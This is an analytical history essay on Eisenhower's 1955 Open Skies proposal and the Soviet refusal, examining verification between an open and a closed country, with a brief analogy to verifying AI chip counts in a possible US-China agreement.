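# Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and the problem of verification between open and closed countries

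## Background: arms inspection between an open and a closed country

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed Open Skies to the Soviet Union at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The two countries would have exchanged plans of their military establishments and photographed each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused. Diplomats returned to the idea several times, and in 1992 a group of mostly European and North American states signed a Treaty on Open Skies. The original dispute still interests students of arms control because foreigners could learn a great deal about American forces without asking permission, but very little about Soviet ones.

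### Verification and monitoring

Verification means using monitoring data to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. It also requires deciding how much doubt is acceptable.

Countries can monitor each other's arms unilaterally or cooperatively. Unilateral monitoring needs no cooperation from the country being observed. It includes espionage, reading newspapers and other published sources and, in later years, satellites. Cooperative monitoring requires the observed country's permission and includes agreed overflights, inspections and official declarations of what a country owns. If two neighbours agreed to keep no more than two cars each, one could monitor the other unilaterally by counting the cars in the drive from the pavement, or cooperatively by looking inside the garage at the other's invitation.

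Even after looking inside the garage, the first neighbour can't be sure there isn't a third car parked a few streets away. The neighbour has to decide whether that possibility is serious enough to call off the agreement, and that depends on what a hidden car could do. Similarly, a few hidden bombs matter much more if the other side has given up all of its own than if it has kept hundreds.

Openness is asymmetric when one state's activities are already much more visible to its rival than the rival's are to it, as when one neighbour parks on the street and the other behind a high wall. This describes the United States and the Soviet Union in 1955 fairly well, with the United States as the more open country.

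### What each side could learn about the other

A foreign general staff could find much of what it wanted to know about the United States in shops and libraries. The US Geological Survey sold detailed topographic maps to the public. Congress published the military budget, along with edited transcripts of the hearings at which generals and admirals defended it. American officials worried about how much Soviet-bloc representatives were collecting in this way. One study, now in the CIA's public reading room, includes an appendix with examples of the unclassified strategic intelligence these representatives were obtaining in the country. The study also discusses restricting information at the source, asking distributors and salespeople to withhold material voluntarily, and placing further limits on the representatives themselves.

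Soviet agents could also hire an aeroplane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) claimed that anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory from a private aircraft without much risk. The magazine advocated American airpower and gave no basis for the figure, which is best read as meaning "nearly everything". It also assumed, without offering evidence, that Soviet agents had already taken the pictures.

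The article is a fair example of what the American press printed. Any reader in October 1956 could learn from it that the Air Force and the Army disagreed inside the Pentagon about force levels, that Washington had offered to cut its armed forces to 2.5 million men, and that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had proposed reducing them to 2 million by 1960. The Soviet press did not print such arguments between Soviet marshals.

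Soviet public maps were deliberately unreliable. The town of Sarov, where Soviet scientists designed their first atomic bomb, disappeared from published maps in the late 1940s, and outsiders could not enter it. In 1988 the head of the Soviet mapping agency, Viktor Yashchenko, admitted that the agency had falsified its public maps for about half a century, moving roads and rivers and distorting the layout of towns. Aerial photography could not supply the missing information. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American reconnaissance aircraft in 1956 could not fly far past the Soviet frontier without being shot down, and camera-carrying balloons went wherever the wind took them.

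Travel is the hardest part of the comparison because the two countries' formal restrictions came to look alike. The Soviet government had restricted foreigners' movements since 1941, according to a draft State Department note in the Reagan Library. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State* transmits the Soviet note of 16 May that year, which set conditions on journeys by foreign diplomats, consuls and embassy staff. The United States tried for years to get such rules abolished, then imposed similar ones. On 3 January 1955 it closed parts of the country to Soviet citizens, and a NATO paper records that it chose the areas partly for reciprocity. *Papier-Mache Bars*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that week, put the closed share at 27 per cent of the country. Slate's *Cold War Map Shows Areas Prohibited to Soviet Travelers* (2013) reports that most ports,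 coastlines and weapons facilities were off limits, as were industrial centres and several cities in the segregated South.

According to the Library of Congress (2017), which holds a 1957 State Department map of the closed areas, each country left about 70 per cent of its territory open to the other's citizens. The Crimson's editors, however, complained that the Soviet Union had closed a much larger area. A later CIA report helps to explain how both descriptions could seem right. In July 1966 the Soviet government reduced its officially closed area from 26.5 to 23 per cent of the country. Yet travellers had to register every trip in advance, even in open areas, and the authorities followed and harassed them to keep them away from anything of military or industrial importance. The CIA estimated that official and unofficial restrictions together closed over 95 per cent of the country to foreign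 observation. That estimate dates from eleven years after Open Skies, and conditions in 1955 may have differed somewhat.

The American restrictions were also much easier to get around. They allowed Soviet citizens to cross closed areas by train or plane, and they did not restrict access to the maps, hearings or newspapers.

Even the United States kept the size of its nuclear stockpile and the designs of its weapons secret, and no hired aeroplane could have revealed either. But the Soviet Union could easily find out where American bases and factories were and roughly what went on in them, while the United States lacked that kind of knowledge about the Soviet Union.

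### The fear of surprise attack

Those locations mattered because a nuclear war might begin with a surprise attack on the other side's bombers. In 1955 both countries relied mainly on bombers to deliver their nuclear weapons, and bombers spend most of their time on the ground. An attacker who caught them there could destroy the other side's means of hitting back, but one who failed would suffer a nuclear attack in return. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles raised this with the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, a week after the Geneva summit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his belief that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping destruction by retaliation. On this reasoning, anything that made surprise impossible would also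 remove the motive for attack.

Eisenhower had already set 42 engineers and scientists to work on the problem under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied American offensive forces, continental defence and intelligence. According to MIT AeroAstro, the institute's aerospace department, they held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations between September 1954 and February 1955, and on 14 February delivered a 190-page report on the threat of surprise attack. Eisenhower's *Opening Statement at the Geneva Conference* (1955) suggested that governments might approach arms limitation by first finding dependable ways to inspect military establishments, so that neither a sudden attack nor a secret breach of an agreement could take anyone by surprise. Soviet officers were also worried about surprise attack, and for months before the summit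 their armed forces' newspapers had printed articles on its danger in the atomic age.

### Why negotiators turned away from nuclear material

Earlier disarmament talks had concentrated on the material inside the bombs. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so accounting for every kilogram ever made would, in principle, account for every bomb. In practice, inspectors cannot measure past production precisely enough. Suppose a country has produced 10,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can reconstruct that total to within 2 per cent. The margin of error would be 200 kilograms, enough for about thirty bombs like the one that destroyed Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kilograms. That much plutonium would fit in a small building. Posting inspectors at every reactor would not help much, because they would see only what the reactors produced from then on. For earlier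 years they would depend largely on records kept by the government under suspicion.

In March 1955, American negotiators warned of the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials", according to a US government chronology in the online archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. They therefore doubted that any plan then in sight could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Eisenhower repeated the admission at Geneva, in a speech printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*. He told the other leaders that the United States had found no inspection method that would ensure the elimination of nuclear weapons, and no accounting method that would show what a country really spent on arms.

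Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) describes the result as a shift of emphasis from fissile material to arms and armed forces, and then, during 1955 and 1956, towards warning of surprise attack. Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed special assistant for disarmament in March 1955, pressed hardest for the change inside the American government. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) sets out the plan Stassen presented on 26 May. The United States would stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons and try instead to control the means of delivering them. Each side would report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance. If inspectors found an unreported movement, they would have a strong sign of hostile intent.

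Under Stassen's plan, inspectors had to notice preparations for a large attack, which was far easier than finding every weapon. The United States could therefore accept more doubt. When Vice President Richard Nixon asked about bringing in China, Stassen replied that the United States would keep its own large nuclear force during the first phase, so it need not worry much if the Soviet Union smuggled a few bombs to China. Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, those few bombs could have been decisive. But inspectors would still need to see a great deal of the other country's territory, which the Soviet Union did not allow.

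### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955

By then the Soviet government had put forward its own answer. Its delegation presented a new disarmament plan on 10 May 1955 in London, to a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated behind closed doors. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, give a detailed account. The plan moved a long way towards Western positions:

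- It accepted Western ceilings on manpower, 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China and 650,000 for Britain and France, where Soviet negotiators had previously wanted everyone to cut by a third.
- It accepted a single international control organ, and the Western view of when nuclear disarmament should take place.
- It called for an end to nuclear tests in the first stage. No great power had proposed that before.
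- It called for the closure of all overseas bases in 1956 and 1957, a demand that fell mainly on the United States.

Soviet diplomats, who for years had asked for a simple ban on nuclear weapons, also acknowledged in the plan that a government could evade international control and make atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret. They argued that states distrusted one another too much to let foreign inspectors into the industrial plants on which their security depended, and that an agreement claiming to provide such inspection would create a false sense of security. Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Warsaw Pact conference the next day that it was possible to have controllers without exerting control.

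The plan offered ground control posts instead of a search for hidden bombs. During the first stage of cuts in conventional forces, international observers would take up fixed positions at large ports, railway junctions, main motor highways and airfields. The posts rested on the assumption that a country preparing a major attack would have to move men and equipment in large numbers, and that observers at the right junctions would see them pass. Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower at Geneva that the posts would reveal any forward movement of forces.

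Western delegates were pleased and a little suspicious. Jules Moch of France called the move historic but added that it looked too good to be true. The posts had an obvious weakness. As Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out the following year, bombers or missiles could strike first, and the mass movement of troops could come afterwards. Soviet officials also hadn't made clear whether the posts would be mobile or what instruments and communications they would have. Eisenhower thought the scheme impractical because it needed so many inspectors, and, according to the State Department memorandum, he took Khrushchev's defence of it as a sign that Soviet leaders were still thinking mainly about land warfare. The criticism about bombers is strong, although observers on airfields might have noticed some preparations for an air attack.

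The two sides also disagreed, less conspicuously, about the inspectors' right of access. The Western powers wanted inspectors to enter any installation they judged necessary. Soviet negotiators offered unrestricted access only to objects that the parties had specified in advance, and Clemens and Griffiths count this among the differences that the May plan left open. In a country with good public maps and a free press, an inspector can compare such a list with other evidence and ask about whatever is missing, but in the Soviet Union of 1955 there was little such evidence. Fixed posts suited a closed country for much the same reason, since they would have shown foreigners the traffic through certain junctions and revealed nothing more about the rest of the territory.

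### Counting AI chips

Counting AI chips, the processors used to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series, poses a similar difficulty. If the United States and China agreed to limits that depend on how many of these chips each country holds, they would need chip accounting, which means estimating or verifying that number from records of production, trade, retirement and location. The output of US-aligned manufacturers is widely reported, while Chinese output is not, so China, like the Soviet Union, would start out knowing much more about its rival than its rival knew about it. As with plutonium, the count would also have to include what each country produced before inspections began. If American negotiators propose that each side open its factories and data centres on equal terms, their Chinese counterparts may object, as Soviet leaders did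 to aerial photography, that the United States would gain more from the exchange.

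## The 1955 proposal and the Soviet refusal

### From Quantico to Geneva

The Western powers invited the Soviet Union to a summit on 10 May 1955, the same day that Soviet diplomats presented their disarmament plan in London. That left the American government about ten weeks to decide what Eisenhower should propose. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, gathered a panel of experts at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, to produce ideas. Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired the panel. His letter to Rockefeller appears in the State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco*.

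The panel forecast that the United States' lead over the Soviet Union in most kinds of military capability might shrink over the next five years. According to Boulden, the members therefore wanted Eisenhower to use the summit to test whether Soviet leaders were serious about disarmament. If they were not, the United States could start a large programme of military spending to keep its lead. The panel saw no point in an arms agreement that nobody could check, so the test would be whether the Soviet government was willing to let foreigners inspect the country.

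Max Millikan, also of MIT, suggested that the two countries inspect each other from the air, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American negotiators had repeatedly proposed aerial inspection to the Soviet Union since 1945 as a way to check compliance with weapons limits. The panel, however, wanted inspections to begin before any limits were agreed.

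The panel's report, which reached Rockefeller on 10 June, recommended two agreements. Under the first, each country would inspect the other's military installations and weapons, and neither would have to reduce its arms until both had learned how well inspection worked. Under the second, aircraft of any nationality could fly over any country for peaceful purposes once international inspectors had examined and registered them at control points. Soviet diplomats would complain for the next year that Open Skies did not eliminate any weapons, but the panel had left disarmament out on purpose so that negotiators could later base a control plan on what inspectors had proved able to find.

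Some officials disliked the report. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, described the papers as a list of tactical moves for extracting concessions, with no overall strategy for the summit. Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, complained that the panel either did not know or had ignored the basic nature of Soviet and Chinese communism. He objected in particular to its premise that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength, which he thought inconsistent with the size of the communist countries' armed forces.

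Secretary of State Dulles had doubts about the proposal and resented how it was reaching the president. On 12 July Rockefeller gave him a copy of "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", a booklet Rockefeller had prepared for Eisenhower. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, noted that many of its suggestions went against State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that some presidents had taken their foreign policy advice from private advisers, and that he did not want to be secretary of state on those terms. Rockefeller, somewhat bewildered, offered to resign if he had no real role to play. Boulden writes that Dulles also worried that Eisenhower might make an offer to suit the moment and that the United States would regret it later.

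When the summit opened on 18 July, Rockefeller was waiting in Paris, within easy reach of Geneva. He used the time to win over people whose opinions Eisenhower valued. According to the State Department record, he discussed the idea there with Admiral Radford, Harold Stassen, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Anderson and General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's supreme commander in Europe. All of them supported it and, on 19 July, recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram. The next evening they met him in Geneva, and Dulles dropped his objections. Boulden writes that Dulles had come to see "drama and substance" in the proposal and no risk to the United States.

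The group agreed to keep the plan secret from the rest of the American delegation and from the British and French. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955), a newsletter article that drew on press reports, listed Britain, France and Canada among the governments that resented the secrecy.

### The speech of 21 July

Eisenhower spoke on the afternoon of 21 July, with Bulganin in the chair. He began by saying that no arms agreement was reliable unless inspection covered every part of it. Then he addressed the Soviet delegates directly and proposed that their two countries immediately take two steps (Eisenhower 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Each country would give the other a complete "blueprint" of its military establishments throughout its territory. Each would also provide facilities for the other to take as many aerial photographs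 of it as it liked and carry them home to study.

A blueprint in this sense described where forces were and what they consisted of, but did not include engineering drawings. A week later, Stassen and Eisenhower both told the National Security Council that the plan would not require anyone to hand over nuclear weapon designs.

Eisenhower asked the four governments to have their representatives in the United Nations subcommittee study inspection before any arms reductions, perhaps testing methods one at a time. Once a system was shown to work, the United States would reduce its arms along with everyone else, as far as the system could give assured results. He gave no figures or dates for the reductions and called the exchange "but a beginning".

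The lights went out at 4.42 pm, just as Eisenhower finished speaking. He said he hadn't known he would put out the lights with that. When the session resumed, Edgar Faure, the French premier, said that people might come to see 21 July as a turning point for disarmament. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, thought the exchange would greatly increase confidence, and also suggested joint inspection of forces in a strip of central Europe.

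### How the exchange would have worked

Eisenhower's speech left out nearly all the procedure. The American delegation supplied it on 29 August, when Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, presented an outline to the disarmament subcommittee in New York. The exchange would have gone roughly as follows:

1. Each government would hand over its blueprint. This would identify all its major land, sea and air forces, including organised reserves and paramilitary units, and give their strength, equipment, command structure and whereabouts. A second list would give the location of every military plant, facility and installation.
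2. The two sides would deliver this information in stages, beginning with the least sensitive items that would help to guard against surprise attack. A timetable would ensure that each side handed over similar information at the same moment.
3. Observers on the ground would check the information as soon as it arrived. Some would live alongside the other country's forces, and others would staff the control posts that Soviet diplomats had proposed in May.
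4. Each side would photograph the other's territory from its own aircraft, with its own equipment and as often as it wished. A representative of the host country would be on board every flight.

Under the timetable in the second step, both sides would deliver information simultaneously, so either government could stop after any stage without having given much more than it had received. If the United States had instead listed its bomber bases in January and the Soviet Union had promised its own list for June, a quarrel in March would have left the Soviet Union with the American list and the United States with nothing.

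The spot checks and the flights would have caught different kinds of cheating. If a Soviet list showed forty bombers at an airfield, an observer could go there and count them. But a Soviet government that wanted to hide bombers would have left their airfield off the list, and an observer would have had no particular reason to visit the forest where it was hidden. A pilot flying over the forest might have photographed the runway. The American plan therefore needed both the declared information and the freedom to fly anywhere.

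Under the proposal, the host country would provide airfields for the visiting aircraft, and the inspectors would have equipment to report home quickly. Negotiators would still have had to agree on where planes could enter and leave, how officials would clear their crews, and who would control the air traffic.

Nobody had run such a system before, and specialists disagreed about how much it would reveal. Whitmore (1984), in *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*, an article that a professional journal reprinted for an anniversary, gives the view of the chief topographic engineer at the US Geological Survey. He thought that aerial photography could reveal a great deal about military preparations but would raise difficult technical problems. The Federation of American Scientists listed some of the doubts then in circulation, including bad weather, underground factories, camouflage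 and dummy installations. It also reported a more confident view among experts, who believed that trained analysts with modern stereoscopic cameras would soon find anything of military importance. (Stereoscopic photographs show the same ground from two slightly different angles, which lets an analyst judge heights.)

Some Americans were alarmed by the idea of Soviet inspectors. The Christian Science Monitor observed that the plan would put Soviet air force officers alongside General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes over the United States on supposedly peaceful flights, all dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment. Dulles raised this fear at the National Security Council on 28 July and answered that the number of reconnaissance planes might be fairly small, according to the State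 Department record. His answer fits poorly with the August outline, which set no limit on flights. Fixed entry points and an American on board each plane would probably have reassured Knowland more, because controllers would have noticed several hundred planes requesting entry at once.

### Khrushchev at the buffet and Bulganin's letter

Accounts differ on how Bulganin first reacted. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, that Bulganin saw real merit in the proposal and promised to study it sympathetically at once. The American delegation's telegram about the session gives a cooler version, in which Bulganin said the leaders' frank statements would no doubt help solve the problem of disarmament and asked whether the foreign ministers might draft a joint recommendation to the United Nations. A week after the speech, Eisenhower told the National Security Council only that Bulganin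 had indicated the Soviet Union would study the plan.

Khrushchev was much clearer at the buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said that the exchange would help neither disarmament nor security. He argued that the flights would merely confirm the fragments of information that the two countries' intelligence services had about each other. He also said that governments should reduce arms to reduce tension, whereas Eisenhower's plan would let them keep all the arms they had and possibly add more. Khrushchev was polite and said he believed Eisenhower was sincere.

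Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, joined them and said that as a military man he agreed with Khrushchev. Eisenhower replied that Zhukov would surely have paid many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev answered that this was true in wartime.

Eisenhower's accounts of the conversation were harsher. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly a propaganda move. In Eisenhower's memoirs, Khrushchev calls it "nothing more than a bald espionage plot against the USSR". In the memorandum Bohlen drafted at the time, Khrushchev talks about intelligence for both sides, so the phrase "against the USSR" may come partly from Eisenhower's memory. In all three accounts, Khrushchev rejected the plan within hours of hearing it.

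Soviet leaders made their objections public over the following two months. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, on 4 August that aerial photography would achieve little, because both countries were so large that either could hide anything it wanted. He added that the plan covered only American and Soviet territory and left out forces stationed in other states. William Frye, in his Air & Space Forces Magazine article, thought neither objection very serious. He argued that the size of the territory would not matter if there were enough analysts to go through the pictures. He also found the two objections a little inconsistent, and they are, since it is hard to see why anyone should want photographs of more countries if photographs of the Soviet Union would show nothing useful.

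Bulganin's letter to Eisenhower of 19 September was more careful. He had no objection in principle to exchanging information about armed forces, but thought that all states should take part and send their information to an international control body. He argued that inspection had to be tied to disarmament, and that aerial photographs would become important only once governments had agreed to reduce their arms and prohibit atomic weapons. He also returned to the question of foreign bases. He noted that the United States had many and that the Soviet Union had allies of its own, and asked whether the governments concerned would allow foreign aircraft to photograph their territory.

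This last objection was stronger than the one about hiding places. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in allied countries, so inspectors who saw only the continental United States would have missed part of the force that Soviet officers feared. Air & Space Forces Magazine claimed that the United States extended the plan to overseas bases in August, but that date seems too early. In late September, the Federation of American Scientists was still complaining that Stassen had not explained American policy on the bases. American negotiators offered the extension on 7 October. In March 1956, Eisenhower told Bulganin that he would expect inspection to cover both countries' forces abroad if the other nations concerned agreed, a condition that left Bulganin's question open.

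### From Molotov's "concluding stage" to Gromyko

Eisenhower had a heart attack a few days after Bulganin wrote, and sent only a short reply. His *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), dated 11 October, described his plan as a way for both sides to show they had no aggressive intentions, and "not as a cure-all". He added that he would also accept the Soviet ground teams if Bulganin thought they would help.

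Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov gave the fullest set of objections on 10 November, when the four foreign ministers met in Geneva. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* summarises his speech. He repeated Bulganin's complaint about bases and allies and said that the flights would be enormously expensive. He argued that they would not prevent a surprise attack, because the plan had no ground posts. He also said that they would increase tension, because each government would be giving military information to a foreign state that might use it for a surprise attack.

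The remark about ground posts was out of date, because Lodge's outline had included them since August. Molotov's last objection was new. Charles Wilson, the American defence secretary, had told the National Security Council in July that states would be less afraid if they knew where a potential enemy's forces were, but Molotov was concerned about the danger to the state whose forces had been located. A photograph of a bomber base can reassure the other side that no attack is coming, but it can also help that side target the base. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the bombers could survive a first strike, and in 1955 neither country could be sure of that.

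Molotov said that the Soviet Union would look favourably on aerial inspection as one form of control, but only during the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles told Eisenhower that this was some progress, because Soviet officials had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms. Frye thought that Molotov had set the condition so that it would never be met. Both governments had admitted that they could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons, so neither expected to reach the stage at which Soviet officials would allow the flights. Dulles was right that the wording was new, but Frye's reading better explains why Molotov chose it.

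The American government took its case to the United Nations and to the public, and held an exhibition in New York to show how the system would work. Canada had been the first country to endorse the plan. In October its representative, Paul Martin, answered the complaint that the plan lacked disarmament by saying that "a partial answer is better than no answer at all". On 16 December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with no abstentions, to urge the subcommittee to continue its work and give priority to Eisenhower's plan. The Soviet bloc cast the seven votes against.

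The margin somewhat overstated support for the American position, because the resolution also gave priority to the ground posts the Soviets had proposed and to any disarmament that was already feasible with safeguards. Frye, who covered the debate as the Christian Science Monitor's United Nations correspondent, thought the delegates were at times putting as much moral pressure on the United States as on the Soviet Union. Two weeks later Khrushchev attacked Eisenhower's plan in a speech.

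Frye described Soviet replies as growing steadily more hostile, but his own evidence for early 1956 is mixed. In a February letter, Bulganin dropped the word "final" and wrote that both sides could agree on methods of aerial control. In March the Soviet delegation proposed a plan under which governments would consider aerial photography at an unspecified stage of disarmament, once they trusted one another more. The United States meanwhile suggested testing aerial photography in a small area.

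Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, ended this brief thaw. He complained in April that the American paper separated control from any practical disarmament and depended on conditions nobody could fulfil. By the summer he was saying that "notorious photo-reconnaissance flights" had nothing to do with disarmament or even with control. Frye noticed that the Soviet government had called aerial photography a method of control only a few months earlier.

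Nearly all these statements, from Khrushchev's at the buffet onwards, include the complaint that Open Skies contained no disarmament, and the United States had made that complaint easy to believe. In the subcommittee's meetings of August and September 1955, Stassen placed a reservation on all earlier American disarmament proposals, in effect shelving them. These included the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men that Soviet negotiators had accepted in May. At that level the United States would have had to thin out or abandon its overseas bases, and the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office could not agree on a replacement figure. American diplomats called Open Skies the "gateway to disarmament", but when Soviet diplomats asked what disarmament would follow, the Americans had no agreed answer until the following spring, when they offered 2.5 million. The British and French governments,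 whose voters wanted disarmament, were nearly as uncomfortable with this as the Russians were.

### Explanations that Soviet leaders did not give

American observers suspected that the stated objections were not the real ones. Frye offered the best-known alternative explanation in October 1956, writing that Open Skies would "not be an equal bargain" because the United States would learn far more from it than the Soviet Union would.

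Others had made the argument sooner. The Federation of American Scientists, citing the Christian Science Monitor of 31 August, reported on 26 September 1955 that people generally agreed the United States stood to gain much more than the Soviet Union. Frye wrote for the Monitor, so his version and the Federation's may not be independent. On 2 August, less than two weeks after the speech, a Washington Post reader had more bluntly compared Eisenhower's offer to a request for a perfect map of bomber targets in the Soviet Union.

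A short search of English-language sources turned up no Soviet official who made this argument in 1955 or 1956, though Russian-language records may contain one. Soviet spokesmen came close when they said the flights would give the US Air Force its targets, as did Molotov when he talked about information that an attacker could use. But they were complaining about what the Soviet Union would lose, without comparing it with what Soviet officers would have learned about America. In Bohlen's account, Khrushchev spoke as if the two intelligence services would benefit in much the same way.

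Soviet leaders had a good reason to keep quiet about the comparison even if they believed it. To say publicly that the bargain was unequal, they would have had to admit that their country was much more secretive than the United States and explain how they already knew so much about American bases. Their behaviour in the negotiations fits the argument fairly well. By Frye's account, they refused to discuss the warning system, including the flights, until the United States settled on a level of forces. If the Americans wanted the intelligence, they would have to give up their overseas bases in return. Soviet negotiators would hardly have asked for so much if they had thought the flights were equally valuable to both sides, though they may simply have noticed how badly Eisenhower wanted an agreement.

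Decades later, Khrushchev's son Sergei gave a different reason. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, he writes that the Soviet Union was hiding its weakness in 1955, and that his father feared Western governments would be tempted to strike first if they discovered it. In Geneva, Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure about Open Skies, which Khrushchev took home and showed to his son. The first of its photographs, all taken from six miles up, showed a whole city, and the last showed a man reading a newspaper in a courtyard. Khrushchev admired the technology and concluded that he must keep American planes out of Soviet skies.

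This is the closest thing to a Soviet source on Khrushchev's private reasons. His son recalled it long after the event, and it shows Khrushchev in a sympathetic light. Still, it agrees with what Molotov said in November 1955 about information that an attacker could use. It also fits American opinion at the time. The scientists' newsletter reported in September 1955 that the Soviet Union had apparently built a fleet of intercontinental bombers in secret. If the Soviet government had fewer bombers than Americans believed, it had a strong motive to stop them from counting.

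Weakness and unequal gains could both explain the Soviet refusal, but they would call for different remedies. If Soviet leaders objected to the inequality, American negotiators could have tried to offer something else in exchange, or to limit the flights so that both sides learned about the same amount. If Soviet leaders were hiding weakness, even an equal exchange would have been dangerous for them, because the Americans would still have seen how little the Soviets had.

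Frye also suggested that Soviet leaders wanted to hide their forced-labour camps, which would have shown up in the photographs and made excellent American propaganda. He offered no evidence for this beyond its plausibility. By his own account, the authorities were reportedly breaking up the camps during the following year, yet Soviet diplomats became more hostile to the flights in the summer of 1956. The camps may have been one of several reasons for refusing in 1955, but they do not explain the later refusal.

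### Whether the American offer was sincere

At Geneva, Khrushchev seemed unsure how seriously to take the proposal. At the buffet, he told Eisenhower that he thought the president was sincere. The next day, according to Eisenhower, Khrushchev told a group that some people at a conference always made proposals they knew others would reject, just to win a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

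American officials certainly valued the proposal as propaganda. Rockefeller had put the word "psychological" in the title of his booklet, and Dulles changed his mind partly because the proposal was dramatic. In an August letter in the State Department records, Lodge told Stassen that it had won the United States a "position of unprecedented advantage", which he did not want to lose. Frye assumed that the purpose of publicising aerial inspection was to put as much moral pressure as possible on the Soviet government.

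The best evidence that the proposal was more than propaganda is the record of the National Security Council's meeting on 28 July, where officials had no foreign audience to impress. Dulles asked his colleagues not to follow up the plan as if it were a propaganda stunt. He wanted to send the Soviet government a note with more detail and wait at least a month before criticising it for failing to accept. Stassen said that his staff were already working on the plan and drafting such a note. Eisenhower was willing to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals if that would help. He had already offered Khrushchev at the buffet to accept the Soviet plan in exchange for Soviet acceptance of the American one, but Khrushchev had left without answering.

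Dulles also told the meeting with some satisfaction that the summit had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. He seems to have seen no conflict between this and his advice to treat the plan seriously, and the two could be compatible. The Quantico panel had wanted to test Soviet intentions, and such a test works only if the offer is real. If Soviet leaders had accepted, the United States would have had to let their aircraft in.

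Eisenhower's later remarks also suggest that he meant the offer seriously. He wrote in his memoirs that after the buffet he stopped trying to sound out Bulganin and spent the rest of the conference trying to persuade Khrushchev. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956), written in March, went well beyond the original plan. If air and ground inspection worked satisfactorily, he wrote, the United States would be prepared to work out arrangements under which no country would use newly produced fissionable material to enlarge its stock of nuclear weapons. He would hardly have needed to add this if he had wanted only a Soviet refusal to quote, though he could have been willing to carry out the offer without expecting the Soviets to accept it.

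His government's commitment to disarmament is harder to establish. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists quoted a press report that Air Secretary Donald Quarles had told foreign air attachés that American security would rest on keeping overwhelming atomic air power rather than abolishing it. In the same March letter, Eisenhower told Bulganin that both countries would keep very large forces, including nuclear weapons, during the early phases. The evidence suggests that he and his advisers were sincere about inspection but had not decided what they would give up afterwards.

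The offer itself does not prove much about American goodwill, because Eisenhower had good reasons to make it whether or not he was sincere. Soviet officers could already find most American bases without it, so he was giving away less than the words "complete blueprint" implied. If Khrushchev accepted, American analysts would get their first good look at the Soviet interior, and if he refused, American diplomats could tell the world that he had something to hide.

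## Why equal access gives unequal gains

Frye wrote that Open Skies would not be an equal bargain, but he didn't say how unequal. An example with invented numbers shows where the inequality came from.

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each have 1,000 military sites. Soviet intelligence already knows where 900 of the American sites are, mostly from published sources. American intelligence has found only 300 of the Soviet ones. The two countries then allow each other unlimited flights, and the photographs raise both totals to 950, a gain of 50 sites for the Soviet Union and 650 for the United States.

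| | Known before the flights | Known after | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sites known to Moscow | 900 | 950 | 50 |
| Soviet sites known to Washington | 300 | 950 | 650 |

Each country has given the other the same right to fly over its territory, yet American analysts have found 13 times as many new sites as Soviet analysts. The United States gains more because it knew less at the start, and the flights bring both sides to about the same level of knowledge.

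The number of sites is a crude measure of their value to an attacker. If the sites were bomber bases, an air force that knew of only 300 would gain little by attacking them, because bombers from the other 700 could retaliate. An air force that knew of 950 might start to think it could win. In this example, American planners reach that point only because of the flights, whereas Soviet planners were already close to it.

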